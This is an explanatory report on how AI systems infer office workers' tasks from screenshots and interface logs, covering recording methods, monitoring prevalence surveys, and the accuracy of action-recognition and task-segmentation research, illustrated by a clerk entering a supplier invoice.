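# Using AI to infer employees' work from screen capture: accuracy, surveillance and worker reactions

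## What is recorded on a work computer, and why

Employers install employee monitoring software, which critics call bossware, to record what staff do on their computers. Depending on the product and its settings, it logs keystrokes and clicks, lists the applications and websites a person opens, and takes screenshots. For most of its history, the software produced raw data, such as keystroke counts or folders of screenshots that a manager might not open. AI models can now use the same data to describe in ordinary sentences what task a person was doing and how they did it. The reliability of those descriptions depends first on what the software recorded.

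### Half an hour at a desk

Suppose a purchasing clerk starts on a supplier's invoice just after ten o'clock. The clerk opens an email, reads the attached invoice and types its number and amount into the accounting system. The amount does not match the purchase order. After a short chat with a colleague, the clerk phones the supplier and learns that somebody there swapped two digits. The clerk corrects the figure, spends two minutes booking a dentist's appointment, and posts the invoice. A thorough recorder would keep something like these lines, with many more clicks in between.

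| Time | Action | Application | Window title | Element | Value entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | click | email | Invoice 4471, Brandt Ltd | attachment | |
| 10:03:40 | text input | accounting | New supplier invoice | "Invoice no." field | 4471 |
| 10:04:05 | text input | accounting | New supplier invoice | "Amount" field | 1,280.00 |
| 10:09:31 | window change | chat | Marta | | |
| 10:19:02 | text input | accounting | New supplier invoice | "Amount" field | 1,208.00 |
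| 10:24:47 | window change | browser | Book an appointment | | |
| 10:27:20 | click | accounting | New supplier invoice | "Post" button | |

The log has no line for the phone call from 10:11 to 10:18, which was probably the most useful part of the half-hour.

Each line is an interface event, meaning one recorded user action, such as a click, a key press or a change of window, with its time. The entries for application, window title, element and value are interface attributes, the structured facts that software reports about an event. The full list in time order is an interaction log, which research papers call a UI log. Abb and Rehse (2022), in *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, compared nine commercial recording tools with twelve ways researchers had built such logs. Six attributes kept recurring. Five are in the table, counting the time and the kind of action,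 and the sixth is the element's place in the interface, such as the worksheet and workbook that contain a cell. All nine commercial tools record the value a user types. The paper's sample log of a five-step job in business software has 20 events, and the first contains the user's password in plain text.

The application can record the attributes if its maker has built in logging. Otherwise, a separate recorder saves the screen coordinates of each action and uses optical character recognition (software that extracts text from images) to identify which part of the interface was at those coordinates.

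Screen capture records still images or video of a computer's display, either at intervals or whenever the user acts. A recorder that takes a picture every five minutes would keep six or seven from the clerk's half-hour, and could easily miss the moment of posting the invoice. One that takes a picture at every click would catch it, along with everything else on the screen, including whatever Marta wrote. Most of the commercial tools that Abb and Rehse reviewed store such images alongside the log to show where on the screen each action took place.

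### Supervision, task mining and training data

The oldest reason for keeping these records is to supervise individuals. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, defines digital monitoring as collecting and processing information in order to influence and manage the people it comes from. A supervisor wants to know whether someone was working, on what, and perhaps how fast. This requires records that identify the worker by name, as does tracing a leaked file. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, a New York Times investigation in 2022 found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked the productivity of individual workers. British managers give wider reasons. In a survey by the Chartered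 Management Institute, a professional body, 53% supported monitoring on employer-owned devices, and Waller (2025), in *Monitoring your teams*, lists protection of the firm's reputation and computer systems, regulatory compliance and productivity among their reasons, though it is doubtful whether monitoring raises performance.

Task mining instead analyses recorded computer use to find out how people carry out tasks, usually to standardise or automate them. A company's accounting system will show that somebody posted invoice 4471, but not that the clerk copied the figures by hand from an email and had to phone the supplier. *Robotic Process Automation Using Process Mining* (El-Gharib and Amyot, 2022) explains that firms want this detail because software robots can repeat routine office work only if somebody specifies every step and condition, and the usual way of finding the steps, through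 interviews and workshops, is slow and prone to error. The paper lists three uses for task mining: discovering and improving tasks, optimising the workforce, and automation.

An analyst who wants to automate invoice entry needs to know the order of the steps, how they vary, how long they take and how often they recur. It also helps to know which events came from the same person, but a random number can show this as well as a name can. Abb and Rehse list user identifiers among the attributes that only a few research logs include. Workforce optimisation is more intrusive because it concerns how much time each person spends on each task. A company that adds names to a task-mining log has most of what a supervisor would ask for.

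The newest reason is to collect examples for training AI agents that operate computers as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. Meta gave this as its purpose for recording its own employees' computers in 2026. Each training example pairs the screen just before an action with the action the person took. From the invoice form with its wrong amount, and ideally the goal as well, the model has to predict the next click or entry, and the clerk's actual correction is used as the right answer. The recording has to be more detailed than one made for a supervisor. An image every five minutes is nearly useless for training, because each image must match an action to the moment, down to the position of the pointer. Training doesn't require the clerk's identity, though a developer may want to know that the examples come from people who do the job well. Removing the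 clerk's name from the log does not remove it from the images, where it may appear in the corner of the email window.

### How many employers do it

The best official figure on screen monitoring comes from a survey that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) reports that 11% of 70,316 workers said their employer monitors "keystrokes, screen, or document usage". The figure does not separate the three. The share ranged from 4% in Hungary to 20% in Malta and Luxembourg. It was 21% in banking and 28% among bank tellers, though only 131 tellers answered. Far more workers overall said their employer electronically tracks working hours (37%) or entry and exit (36%).

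The 11% includes workers whose employers log only document use, so it is an upper limit on the share of EU workers who know that their employer captures their screen. Some workers will not know, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues warn that unawareness may lower their estimates. Only about half of respondents said their employer had explicitly informed them about its monitoring. Other European sources are even more limited. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), also at the Joint Research Centre, judge that most EU-level data do not sufficiently cover the range of monitoring practices.

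American figures are much higher but vaguer. In July 2024 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,273 US workers for a study published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports that 68% experienced at least one form of electronic monitoring. The most common form was monitoring of work phones, tablets or computers, which affected 52%, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The same article cites a survey of 18,429 working adults that Gallup and several partners ran in January and February 2025. In that survey, 42% of employees said that technology monitors their work performance at least a little, and 17% were unsure. Neither survey separates screen capture from other kinds of monitoring.

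Part of the gap between 11% and 52% comes from wording, since the EU survey asked separately about internet use (14%), calls and emails (12%) and social media (7%). But even if no respondent had said yes to more than one item, these three and the 11% one would total only 44%, so some of the gap is probably real. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions may keep the numbers down in countries such as Germany and Greece.

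Surveys of employers also suggest that monitoring is common, but they don't establish how many firms record screens. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In results from 2025, 90% of US managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Headlines about "90% of employers" tend to come from this survey. However, the category includes software that draws up rosters, and the OECD's list of seven monitoring uses, which range from work speed to fatigue, doesn't mention screens or keystrokes.

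In a 2025 Chartered Management Institute poll of over 900 managers in Britain, 14% reported recording of screen activity, compared with 39% for log-in times, 36% for browser history and 35% for email content (Management-Issues, *UK workplace surveillance study*, 2025). Only 30% to 36% of managers, depending on where their staff work, said their organisation monitors staff at all. That is fewer than reported log-in tracking, so the 14% may be a share of monitoring organisations only. If so, about 5% of all organisations would record screens. ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management* reports that nearly a third of the managers did not know what their employer tracks.

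The United States has nothing as specific from an official or academic source. A review by the federal audit office, GAO, names computer monitoring software among employers' tools, but it rests on 217 public comments and cannot give a percentage. The employment law firm Littler Mendelson surveyed 515 in-house lawyers, executives and human-resources staff in 2023. PropertyCasualty360's *Are you respecting their dignity* (2023) reports that 45% of their companies used tools such as keystroke loggers, screenshot software and webcam eye-trackers, while 41% did not and were not considering it. For screens alone, ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey* puts real-time tracking at 59% of US employers, which is more than Littler found for the whole group of tools. ExpressVPN sells privacy software and profits from alarm about surveillance, so its figure deserves little weight.

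### From counting keystrokes to describing work

Computerised monitoring dates back to at least 1986, when computer scientists quoted in Equitable Growth's 2026 article described "computerized performance monitoring and control systems" as a subject of controversy. Those systems and many later ones counted keystrokes per hour, minutes without input and time in each application. They would record the clerk's seven-minute phone call only as time without input.

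Screenshots hold far more, and they became a standard feature. The CV website StandOut CV examined 32 monitoring products, and UNLEASH's *Study: almost half of monitoring tools track employees without their knowledge* reports that 75% of them took screenshots and 59% tracked keyboard and mouse activity. These figures describe what the products can do, and employers may leave the features off. But a person had to look at the screenshots. If a recorder takes an image every five minutes, a manager of fifty people receives 4,800 images in an eight-hour day, and viewing each for five seconds would take six hours and forty minutes. In practice, managers could check a suspicion or look at a small sample. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University who reviews research on monitoring, told Knowable Magazine, in an article republished by Scientific American, that many firms end up with "terabytes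 of data on a drive somewhere" and no idea what to do with it.

Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text, removed that limit when they became widely available in 2023. Software can send such a model a screenshot, ask it what the user is doing, and get back a sentence like "The user is entering a supplier invoice whose total differs from the purchase order." Optical character recognition could already extract the words and figures from the image, but somebody then had to write rules for each application to interpret them, and a redesigned form could break the rules. A vision-language model needs no such rules, can read the log lines together with the image, and can process all 4,800 images.

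The change matters most for supervision, because written descriptions are easy to search, add up and attach to a name. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press in August 2026 that AI and data science let employers build "dossiers" on employees (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026). None of the large surveys asked whether software interprets the screens it captures, so they don't show how many employers use software that does.

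### From a click to a conclusion

Getting from the recording to a statement about the clerk takes several inferences. The event is the click at 10:27:20 on a button labelled "Post". The action is what the click accomplished, which was posting an invoice. The task is the larger piece of work that the action served, here dealing with Brandt's invoice. It ran from 10:02 to 10:27, a period that included a chat, a phone call and something involving a dentist. The conclusion is a judgement about the worker, and from this half-hour one could call the clerk slow, careful, or idle for seven minutes.

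Training an agent often requires identifying only actions, and task mining stops at identifying tasks. A supervisor needs the conclusion, and mistakes about the action or the task carry over into it. If a system got the action, the task and the conclusion each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

To measure any of these rates, a tester needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the system's inference. This is easy to get for an event, because the accounting system can confirm that somebody pressed the button. For a task, somebody has to ask the clerk, or the clerk has to note down each task while working, which few people do outside an experiment. For the verdict that the clerk is slow, the closest thing to ground truth may be another manager's opinion.

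## Recognising single actions from screenshots and interface attributes

At 10:19:02 the purchasing clerk typed 1,208.00 over 1,280.00 in the accounting system. A recorder can keep interface attributes and screen images of that moment. Each requires a different method to infer that the clerk corrected the invoice amount, and the two methods fail in different cases.

The attribute record would look like this, using the six fields at the core of the reference model by Abb and Rehse.

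| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Action type | text input |
| Target element | "Amount" field |
| Interface hierarchy | invoice form, in the window "New supplier invoice" |
| Application | accounting system |
| Input value | 1,208.00 |
| Timestamp | 10:19:02 |

The same correction can also be recorded as two screenshots. The first shows 1,280.00 in the "Amount" field, with a yellow warning about the purchase order above it. In the second, the field shows 1,208.00, with only the 8 and the 0 swapped, and the warning is gone.

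### Where the attributes come from

A recorder that hooks into the operating system can easily obtain the action type, the time and the application, because the operating system handles every click and key press before passing it on and tracks which window is in front. Tools differ mainly in how finely they divide actions. Among the research logs that Abb and Rehse reviewed, one separates left, middle and right mouse clicks, while another records "clickButton" directly.

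The target element is harder to identify. The operating system can supply the coordinates of a click, but only the application has a record of what it drew there. Recorders therefore use the accessibility interface, through which applications describe their buttons and fields to screen readers for blind users. A recorder can look up the element at a given point and retrieve its type, its label, the containers around it and often its content.

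Reading an element's attributes from the interface works only if the application's developers wrote the code to support it. Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026), in *TargetFinder*, point out that many never do, and that some programming frameworks make it difficult. Where support is partial, the interface may return the panel around a button, or the entire window, instead of the button itself. They list three earlier attempts to locate the elements people clicked this way. One recovered about 22% of targets on Mac OS X and Linux, and the two on Windows recovered 67% and 74%. These figures are old, and applications may have improved since. Web pages are much easier, because the browser already holds a full description of the page's layout.

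A recorder can take the input value from the key presses or from the finished field. In Abb and Rehse's worked example, the recorder ignores the individual steps of filling in a login form and reads the fields when the user presses the button. This makes the log shorter and leaves out mistyped first attempts. A recorder set up that way for the invoice form would store 1,208.00 when the clerk posted the invoice, with no record of the earlier 1,280.00.

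The hierarchy separates elements that look identical, such as cell A1 in two different worksheets. The reference model has four levels: the element, the group it sits in, the application and the whole system. In this model, an activity is an action type plus a target at one of these levels, and the simplest way to name it is to join the two, as in "input amount". To label it "corrected the amount", software also needs the earlier value. It can find this in the line for 10:04:05, or in an optional field where the recorder stores the element's state at the time. Many logs support neither method, since only about half of the research logs in the review include input values.

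### Rules that turn events into actions

One purposeful action usually consists of several events. Renaming a file, for example, can take a click, pressing F2 and typing. *Log2Plan* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses fixed rules to combine such events into actions. It intercepts mouse, keyboard and window events at the operating-system level and compares them with patterns for 19 kinds of action, including Text Input, Save, Copy, Rename, Login and Switch Focus. A click in a text field, followed by typing and then Enter or Tab, becomes Text Input. Some actions have several patterns because people switch windows or open files in different ways.

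Rules have the advantage that anyone can read them and see why the software chose a label. But they recognise only the exact patterns they describe. Both printed patterns for Text Input begin with a click, so they miss the second entry when a clerk uses the Tab key to move from the invoice number to the amount. The pattern for Delete is a click on the target followed by Ctrl+D, which deletes a file in Windows File Explorer but copies a cell downwards in Excel and bookmarks the page in Chrome. The rule is safe only if it also checks which application is in use.

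Lee and colleagues ran the system on 21 hours of interaction data, in 120 logs collected over three weeks, though their evaluation section describes about 20 hours in 141 files. They did not measure how often the rules chose the right kind of action. Instead, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, grouped the labelled actions into tasks, and they measured how well an AI agent carried out 200 new computer tasks using these as examples. The agent completed 93.4% of subtasks on average with the logs and 58.7% without them. Its success rate on whole tasks was 28.0% without the logs. With them, it was 80.0% in the paper's text but 61.7% in its table, because the text and table seem to give the success rate and the seconds per task the other way round.

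Either way, the logs clearly held useful information, but they could still contain many mislabelled actions. The agent can often work from an imperfect example because it checks each step of its plan against the live screen. A supervisor reading the same log would not have the live screen to check it against.

### Reading an action from images

To recognise an action from a screenshot, software first has to identify what is on the screen. Optical character recognition can read labels and figures but can't identify a button that has only an icon. In *Toward Mining Visual Log of Software*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) counted 2,804 interface elements in 200 screenshots from two photo apps for phones. Of these, 48.3% were text, 39.4% were plain icons, and the rest combined the two. Desktop business software probably has more text than a photo app, but its toolbars also contain many icons.

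Object detectors identify the icons. These models learn from labelled screenshots to draw a box around every element and name its type. Ben Akouche and colleagues trained theirs on 520 desktop screenshots containing 37,919 marked elements, an average of 73 per image. If the recorder has logged a click's coordinates, software can find the box that contains the point and then use the recognised text to find the label. For the clerk's field, the word "Amount" probably stands to the left of the box, so the software also has to connect the two.

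People don't fully agree on where the elements are either. Ben Akouche and colleagues asked three other people to mark 15 of the images again under the same written rules, and the new marks matched the originals with an average F1 score of 0.933. F1 combines precision (the share of reported items that are correct) with recall (the share of true items that are reported), and a perfect score is 1. In an earlier study that they cite, three paid online workers labelled each image and agreed only about 40% of the time. Any error rate measured for software therefore depends on how carefully people labelled the images used to test it.

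If the recording has images but no click coordinates, software must infer the action from the change between two screenshots. A vision-language model can try this without special training, or a model can be trained for this one task. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *Watch and Learn*, using more than 600,000 pairs of screenshots from a program that operated web pages automatically, so the correct action was always on record. They tested it on 600 further pairs, 100 for each of six actions: click, release of the mouse button, scroll, type, wait and move. It named the action correctly in 95.8% of cases, and in 91.7% it also got the details (screen position or text) right. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.5% and 70.5% on the same pairs.

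Typing was the trained model's weakest action, at 86% accuracy. It also matters most in the clerk's case, where the model has to return 1,208.00 and not 1,280.00. The test was easier in one respect, because every pair of images had exactly one action between them. A workplace recorder can ensure that only by taking a screenshot at every event. If the 91.7% accuracy held for office work and errors were independent, software would get every step of a 20-step job right only about 18% of the time.

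### Error rates on recordings of people

*Sharingan* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to extract whole sequences of actions from desktop video with general vision-language models. The software takes one or two frames per second and passes them to the model in batches of ten that overlap by five. For each action, the model gives a kind (click, select, scroll, drag or type), a target and an application. In a second pass, the model removes duplicates, fixes implausible entries and fills gaps. Without this pass, precision for the full action dropped from 68% to 40% in one test.

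The researchers used two sets of recordings. The first had 40 clips of ten seconds or less, which they recorded themselves and which contained 1.3 actions on average. The second had 41 YouTube clips of people using software and websites, with 7.7 actions on average. They relabelled the YouTube clips by hand because many of the existing labels were wrong or incomplete. GPT-4o did best of the four models they tried.

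| Recordings | Kind of action only: recall / precision | Kind, target and application: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 short clips | 83% / 81% | 71% / 68% |
| 41 YouTube clips | 82% / 70% | 53% / 45% |

In a YouTube clip with eight actions, the software would therefore list about nine, of which about four would be fully right. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to compare descriptions of targets, and they note that many elements in these clips are hard to describe unambiguously, even for humans. But the scoring was generous about order, since the right actions in the wrong order would still get full marks.

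Accuracy also varied with the kind of action. The software fully recovered 90% of the actions in short clips made to show clicks and 30% in those made to show dragging, although there were only five dragging clips. Most failures came from visual mistakes, in which the model described things that had not happened or missed things that had. Chen and colleagues drew boxes around the changed areas of the screen to point them out to the model, but precision for the full action fell from 68% to 42%. They attributed the drop to the model focusing on the boxes and neglecting the rest of the screen.

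A year later, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Mentor*, got better results in a narrower setting. Their system suggests quicker ways of working in Excel, so it must first identify what the user did. It takes one frame every five seconds and sends the frames to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, in batches of up to 20. The test used 25 recorded sessions of paid-panel participants doing 14 short jobs, such as inserting a row, editing a formula or renaming a sheet, in workbooks with 6 to 12 rows of made-up data per sheet. The average F1 score was 90.5% when a person checked the model's list against what the participant had done. It was 90.4% when GPT-4.1 did the checking, but this is weaker confirmation because the same model had produced the list.

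The model missed some actions far more often than others. It missed bolding in 58.3% of the sessions where participants had made text bold. It missed 35.7% of font colour changes and 18.8% of column resizings, but only 5.0% of renamed sheets. Yan and colleagues found that most errors involved actions that fell between two frames or changes that were hard to see.

Better AI helps with only one of these two causes. Bold text is still visible in a frame taken five seconds later, so a model that misses it has overlooked something in the image. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models probably overlook less. But no model can recover a menu that opened and closed between two frames. Taking frames more often creates other problems. At one frame per second, the model repeatedly reported the same action, and an hour of video took nearly 41 minutes to process, compared with 6 minutes at one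 frame every five seconds. At ten-second intervals, the system often missed brief events such as pop-up messages.

The uneven misses matter when an employer counts actions per person. Going by these figures, somebody who spent an hour formatting a report would appear to have done less than somebody who spent it renaming sheets and inserting rows, even if both were equally busy. The test was also about as easy as spreadsheet work gets, with 14 set tasks in a tiny workbook and no interruptions from email or phone calls. Yan and colleagues warn that complex macros, links across sheets and specialised work such as financial modelling may be harder for the system.

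### What each kind of evidence misses

A recorder cannot read interface attributes that an application does not supply. Software that a company built for itself may have no accessibility code. Remote desktops are a more common problem. Many firms run their accounting system on a server, and staff see it in a window that shows the server's screen as a picture. A recorder on a clerk's own machine would then log every action, from opening an invoice to posting it, as a click in the remote desktop window. It would still log key presses, but an entry such as "1208.00" would have nothing to indicate that it was an amount. If the employer controls the server, it can install a recorder there as well. Screenshots avoid the problem because they show whatever the clerk can see.

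Screenshots, unlike event logs, leave gaps in time. A recorder that takes one every five minutes might miss the posting of the invoice. The correction at 10:19:02 may still show up, because 1,208.00 stays in the field, but the software could only place it within a five-minute gap and could not determine whether the clerk had typed the number once or four times.

Keyboard shortcuts are hard to recognise from either screenshots or interface attributes. Copying a number changes nothing on the screen, and pasting it looks the same as typing it quickly. An event log records the keys, but a shortcut often has no target element. The reference model therefore attaches "undo" to the application and Ctrl+Alt+Del to the system. When a clerk pastes something, the log records Ctrl+V but not what was pasted, unless the recorder also stores the field's content. There are few measurements of how well shortcuts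 are recognised. Chen and colleagues excluded YouTube videos with keyboard actions other than typing, and none of the six actions that Song and colleagues tested is a shortcut.

A second monitor is mainly a problem for screenshots, because the event log records events from whichever window is active, on any number of monitors. Some recorders may capture only the main display and miss everything the clerk does on the other. Capturing both in one wide image makes everything smaller, because models usually shrink an image before processing it. The detector by Ben Akouche and colleagues scales each screenshot to fit a 640 by 640 pixel square, at which size the median element measures only about nine pixels. With two monitors side by side, that would fall to four or five.

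However, it records only what the clerk operates. If the clerk reads the supplier's email on the second monitor while filling in the form on the first, the reading produces no event, so the attributes contain nothing about the email. A screenshot of both monitors would show the email, but not whether the clerk was looking at it.

### Attributes and images on the same data

No published study seems to have compared how well the same recorded actions can be recognised from attributes alone, from images alone and from both, though an employer choosing a system would want this comparison. The results above can't provide it, because the systems ran on different recordings with different models and scoring, and there is no accuracy figure for the rules in Log2Plan.

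The closest test is older and covers only part of the problem, identifying the element a user clicked but not the action. *Automatically identifying targets users interact with during real world tasks* (Hurst, Hudson and Mankoff, 2010) collected 1,355 targets in eight popular applications. The accessibility interface alone identified 74% of them correctly, the highest of the three rates that Ben Akouche and colleagues list. Combining it with computer vision and machine learning raised the figure to 89%, removing more than half of the errors. The comparison does not show how well images would do by themselves, and computer vision has improved greatly since 2010.

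Research on AI agents that operate phones offers a second, indirect comparison. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) compares agents that receive only the text of the screen with agents that also receive screenshots. The text-only agent could not find the red hang-up button during a call or tell how far a reader had got in an e-book, though both were obvious in the screenshots. Choosing the next step is a different problem from recognising one somebody has already taken, but a recorder that relies on interface attributes would probably also have trouble identifying the hang-up button.

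These results favour using both screenshots and interface attributes, relying mainly on the attributes where they exist. For the clerk's amount, a working accessibility interface returns the exact figure, while a model comparing screenshots has to get two small digits in the right order. Screenshots are most useful where the interface returns only a window or an unlabelled box. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* reaches a similar order of preference for phones, but because screenshots are more invasive than text. An employer could take a screenshot only when the attributes fail to identify the element, and would then collect far fewer images of everything else on the clerk's screen.

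## Grouping actions into tasks

Even a perfect list of the clerk's actions would not show which ones belonged to Brandt's invoice. A person or program has to decide that the email at 10:02, the figures typed into the accounting system and the chat with Marta were one piece of work, and that the dentist's appointment was separate. Researchers use the term segmentation for dividing a continuous log into stretches that belong to separate actions or tasks. The appointment interrupted the clerk's work on the invoice, so the stretches before and after it also have to be joined.

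The application in use is a poor guide to which task an action belongs to. The clerk used three applications for the invoice, and the browser that showed the dentist's website could also have shown Brandt's. Pauses are a poor guide too, because the longest gap in the log was the phone call to the supplier, which was part of the work on the invoice.

People also make mistakes, look for things and start again. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such detours in 38 recordings. People corrected errors in 89% of the recordings and searched around in 87%. They switched tasks in 61%, even though each recording was meant to contain only one assigned task.

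People also disagree about what a task is. In *Detecting Developers' Task Switches and Types*, Meyer, Satterfield and colleagues (2020) defined a task as a work assignment with a specific goal, such as fixing a bug. They gave every participant this definition but still had to drop one who reported a new task at every change of application.

### Classifiers trained on window titles and input activity

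Early systems chose a label from a fixed list. Koldijk (2011) recruited eleven employees of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They worked as usual for two weeks while software recorded their mouse, keyboard and application use. Every five minutes a program proposed one of 12 labels, such as "write report" or "search information", and the participants confirmed or corrected it. Koldijk excluded two participants because they checked only three and six labels.

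For the other nine, Koldijk trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. When trained and tested on the same person, they chose the right label 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the person, and slightly more than 60% on average. Two and a half hours of labelled work brought them to about 80% of their final accuracy. When trained on everyone except the person being tested, they were right only 20% to 30% of the time on average, because people differed both in their mix of tasks and in how much they typed and clicked during the same task. In *Real-time task recognition based on knowledge workers' computer activities* (2012), Koldijk and three colleagues stressed that the method needs little training but has to be trained for each person. An employer would therefore have to ask every worker to label some hours of their own work first.

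Some of the errors were disagreements about the label. A participant analysing data might write a few lines of code to draw a plot and mark the whole period as data analysis, while the classifier labelled the five minutes of coding as programming. Koldijk attributed this to people thinking in terms of the goal, while the software detects the method.

Meyer and colleagues first tried to detect when 25 professional software developers switched tasks. An observer sat behind 12 of them for four hours each and recorded every switch, and the other 13 reported their own switches once an hour over about four workdays. Whenever a developer changed application, a classifier predicted whether the task had changed too. Its accuracy was 84% according to the paper's abstract (the introduction gives 87%), and its predictions fell within 1.6 minutes of the real switch on average. Two earlier detectors, tested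 on six and ten people, had reached 50% and 58%. The classifier then sorted the tasks into nine types, such as development, planned meeting and personal, with 61% accuracy.

Much of the earlier work relied on window titles, assuming that windows used for the same task share words. In Meyer and colleagues' data, window titles and application names carried only about 8% of the weight in detecting task switches and none in identifying the type of task, while typing and mouse activity carried about half in both.

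The 84% includes cases where the classifier correctly reported no switch, which are common because people often change application without changing task. The researchers also discarded 289 of 557 hourly self-reports because participants were not highly confident in them, so the score comes from the hours that people remembered well. The classifier could not detect a change of task inside one application, such as when the clerk finished Brandt's invoice and opened the next supplier's. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show that the clerk had gone back to the same invoice after the dentist's appointment.

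### Cutting the log where a job ends

Task mining has to group together all repetitions of the same routine. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (De Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) describes a program that cuts the interaction log after each action that completes a routine, such as pressing a certain button or sending an email. Someone who knows the work has to list these actions first. The program then counts how often each kind of action occurs in each piece, so a piece with one copy, two pastes and one save becomes the numbers 1, 2 and 1. A standard clustering method groups pieces with similar counts, and each cluster should contain the repetitions of one routine.

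They tested the method on nine artificial logs whose routines were known in advance. To imitate human inconsistency, they deleted actions or inserted random ones, at up to 40% of the steps. On average the method beat three earlier ones at every level of disturbance, though its lead shrank as the disturbance grew. Two of the earlier methods found routines that matched no actual stretch of the log. For one of them, these made up more than three-quarters of the results.

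On a real company log, the method almost perfectly matched the 11 known routines, such as creating a catalogue and setting team goals. However, that log was tidier than ordinary work because de Leoni and colleagues had removed attempts where users closed the window before finishing. After filtering, 6,142 of the original 13,001 executions remained.

This approach would divide the clerk's half-hour wrongly. Suppose the list of completing actions contains "Post" in the accounting system and "Confirm" on booking sites. Because the clerk confirmed the dentist's appointment before posting the invoice, the program would cut at the confirmation. The first piece would contain nearly all the invoice work, which would look like part of booking the appointment, and the second would contain little more than the click on "Post". If "Confirm" is not on the list, the program would treat the booking as part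 of the invoice work. The method assumes that people finish one routine before starting another, which may hold for someone who enters orders all day but not for much other office work.

### Describing a stretch of work in words

Language models can group actions into tasks without a fixed list of labels or training on each worker. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (Verma and Counts, 2026) presents WorkflowView, a Microsoft system that uses text logs rather than screenshots. It first prompts a language model to turn the log into a detailed description in ordinary English, then to reduce that description to a short statement of what the user was trying to do. In an optional third step, the model sorts these statements into categories.

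In Verma and Counts's main test, GPT-4o received the clicks and entries from 2,022 browser tasks on 137 websites and had to state each task. The average similarity in meaning between its statements and the true descriptions was 0.91, where 1 is identical. Such scores can be high even for texts about different things, so a second measure is more useful. When each statement was compared with all 2,022 true descriptions, the right one was the closest in 86% of cases. The model still omitted some details. For example, one user's task was to make a shopping list and add four personal-care items, and the model's statement included the list and the items but not the number.

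Each of these logs contained one complete task, so the test measured how well a model can name a task, not how well it can find where a task begins and ends. The two other tests did not measure this either. In one, a model predicted from activity logs which students would drop out of online courses, and reached an F1 score of 0.90 when the prompts included five examples of each outcome. However, 75.8% of the enrolments ended in dropout. The precision and recall that the paper gives for a nearly identical set-up, 0.81 and 0.97, seem to describe the dropouts alone, and on that measure a program that always predicted dropout would have an F1 score of 0.86.

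The remaining test used June 2025 logs from 50,000 American users of Microsoft Word who had accepted text from its AI assistant. WorkflowView sorted their activity in the half-hour before and after accepting the text into 16 categories. The most common was active editing, at 15% both before and after. The test had no ground truth to check the results against, and some categories overlap, such as formatting text and refining the layout. The logs contained no document text, which Verma and Counts consider a protection for the user, because the system can detect that somebody was formatting text but not that the text was a legal contract. For the same reason, it could not distinguish work on one contract from work on another.

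cotomi Act, a browser assistant from the Japanese technology company NEC, is meant to learn from a user's whole working day. As Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *cotomi Act*, it records actions on websites, changes of tab and periodic screenshots, provided the user has switched recording on. Its basic pipeline has three steps. It cuts the record wherever the user was inactive for a certain time, has a language model summarise each piece, and combines the summaries into a task list, a timeline and wiki pages about how the work is done. With a cut-off of five minutes, the clerk's phone call would split the invoice in two, while the dentist's appointment would stay attached to the work just before it.

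Oyamada and colleagues also built a version in which the language model chooses where to cut. Two annotators compared the two versions' outputs on 50 browsing sessions without knowing which version had produced them, and found the model's cuts gave more accurate and coherent results. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so it is evidence that the model's cuts work better than fixed rules, but it doesn't show how often they were right.

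A separate experiment tested whether the knowledge was useful. An AI agent did routine jobs in business software, such as filtering records and ordering equipment, and could look up notes that the pipeline had made from earlier work. Its success rate rose by up to 10 percentage points from about 51%, and on catalogue orders it rose from 75% to 99%. But the earlier work came from successful runs by AI agents, standing in for human users. Oyamada and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of people would also contain failures, interruptions and detours, and that they have not yet tested the pipeline on these.

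### Task Model Induction, stage by stage

The most complete attempt so far is Task Model Induction (TMI), by Jiang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It turns a recording into a list of tasks, each with an outline of its goals and steps, without requiring the number of tasks in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carries out every stage.

The first stage identifies what each event did. The model receives the recorded operation and the screenshots before and after it. For the clerk's correction, the screenshots would show 1,280.00 change to 1,208.00, and the model would output a description of the change to the amount on Brandt's invoice. This requires a screenshot at every event, or about 1,300 in an average recording of just over an hour.

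The model then works backwards to group events into actions, because an action is complete only when a document has reached its new state, which the model confirms from later events. Next, it works forwards to group actions into activities, such as "correct the invoice amount", because an activity begins when the person takes up a new aim, and the best evidence of that is what came before.

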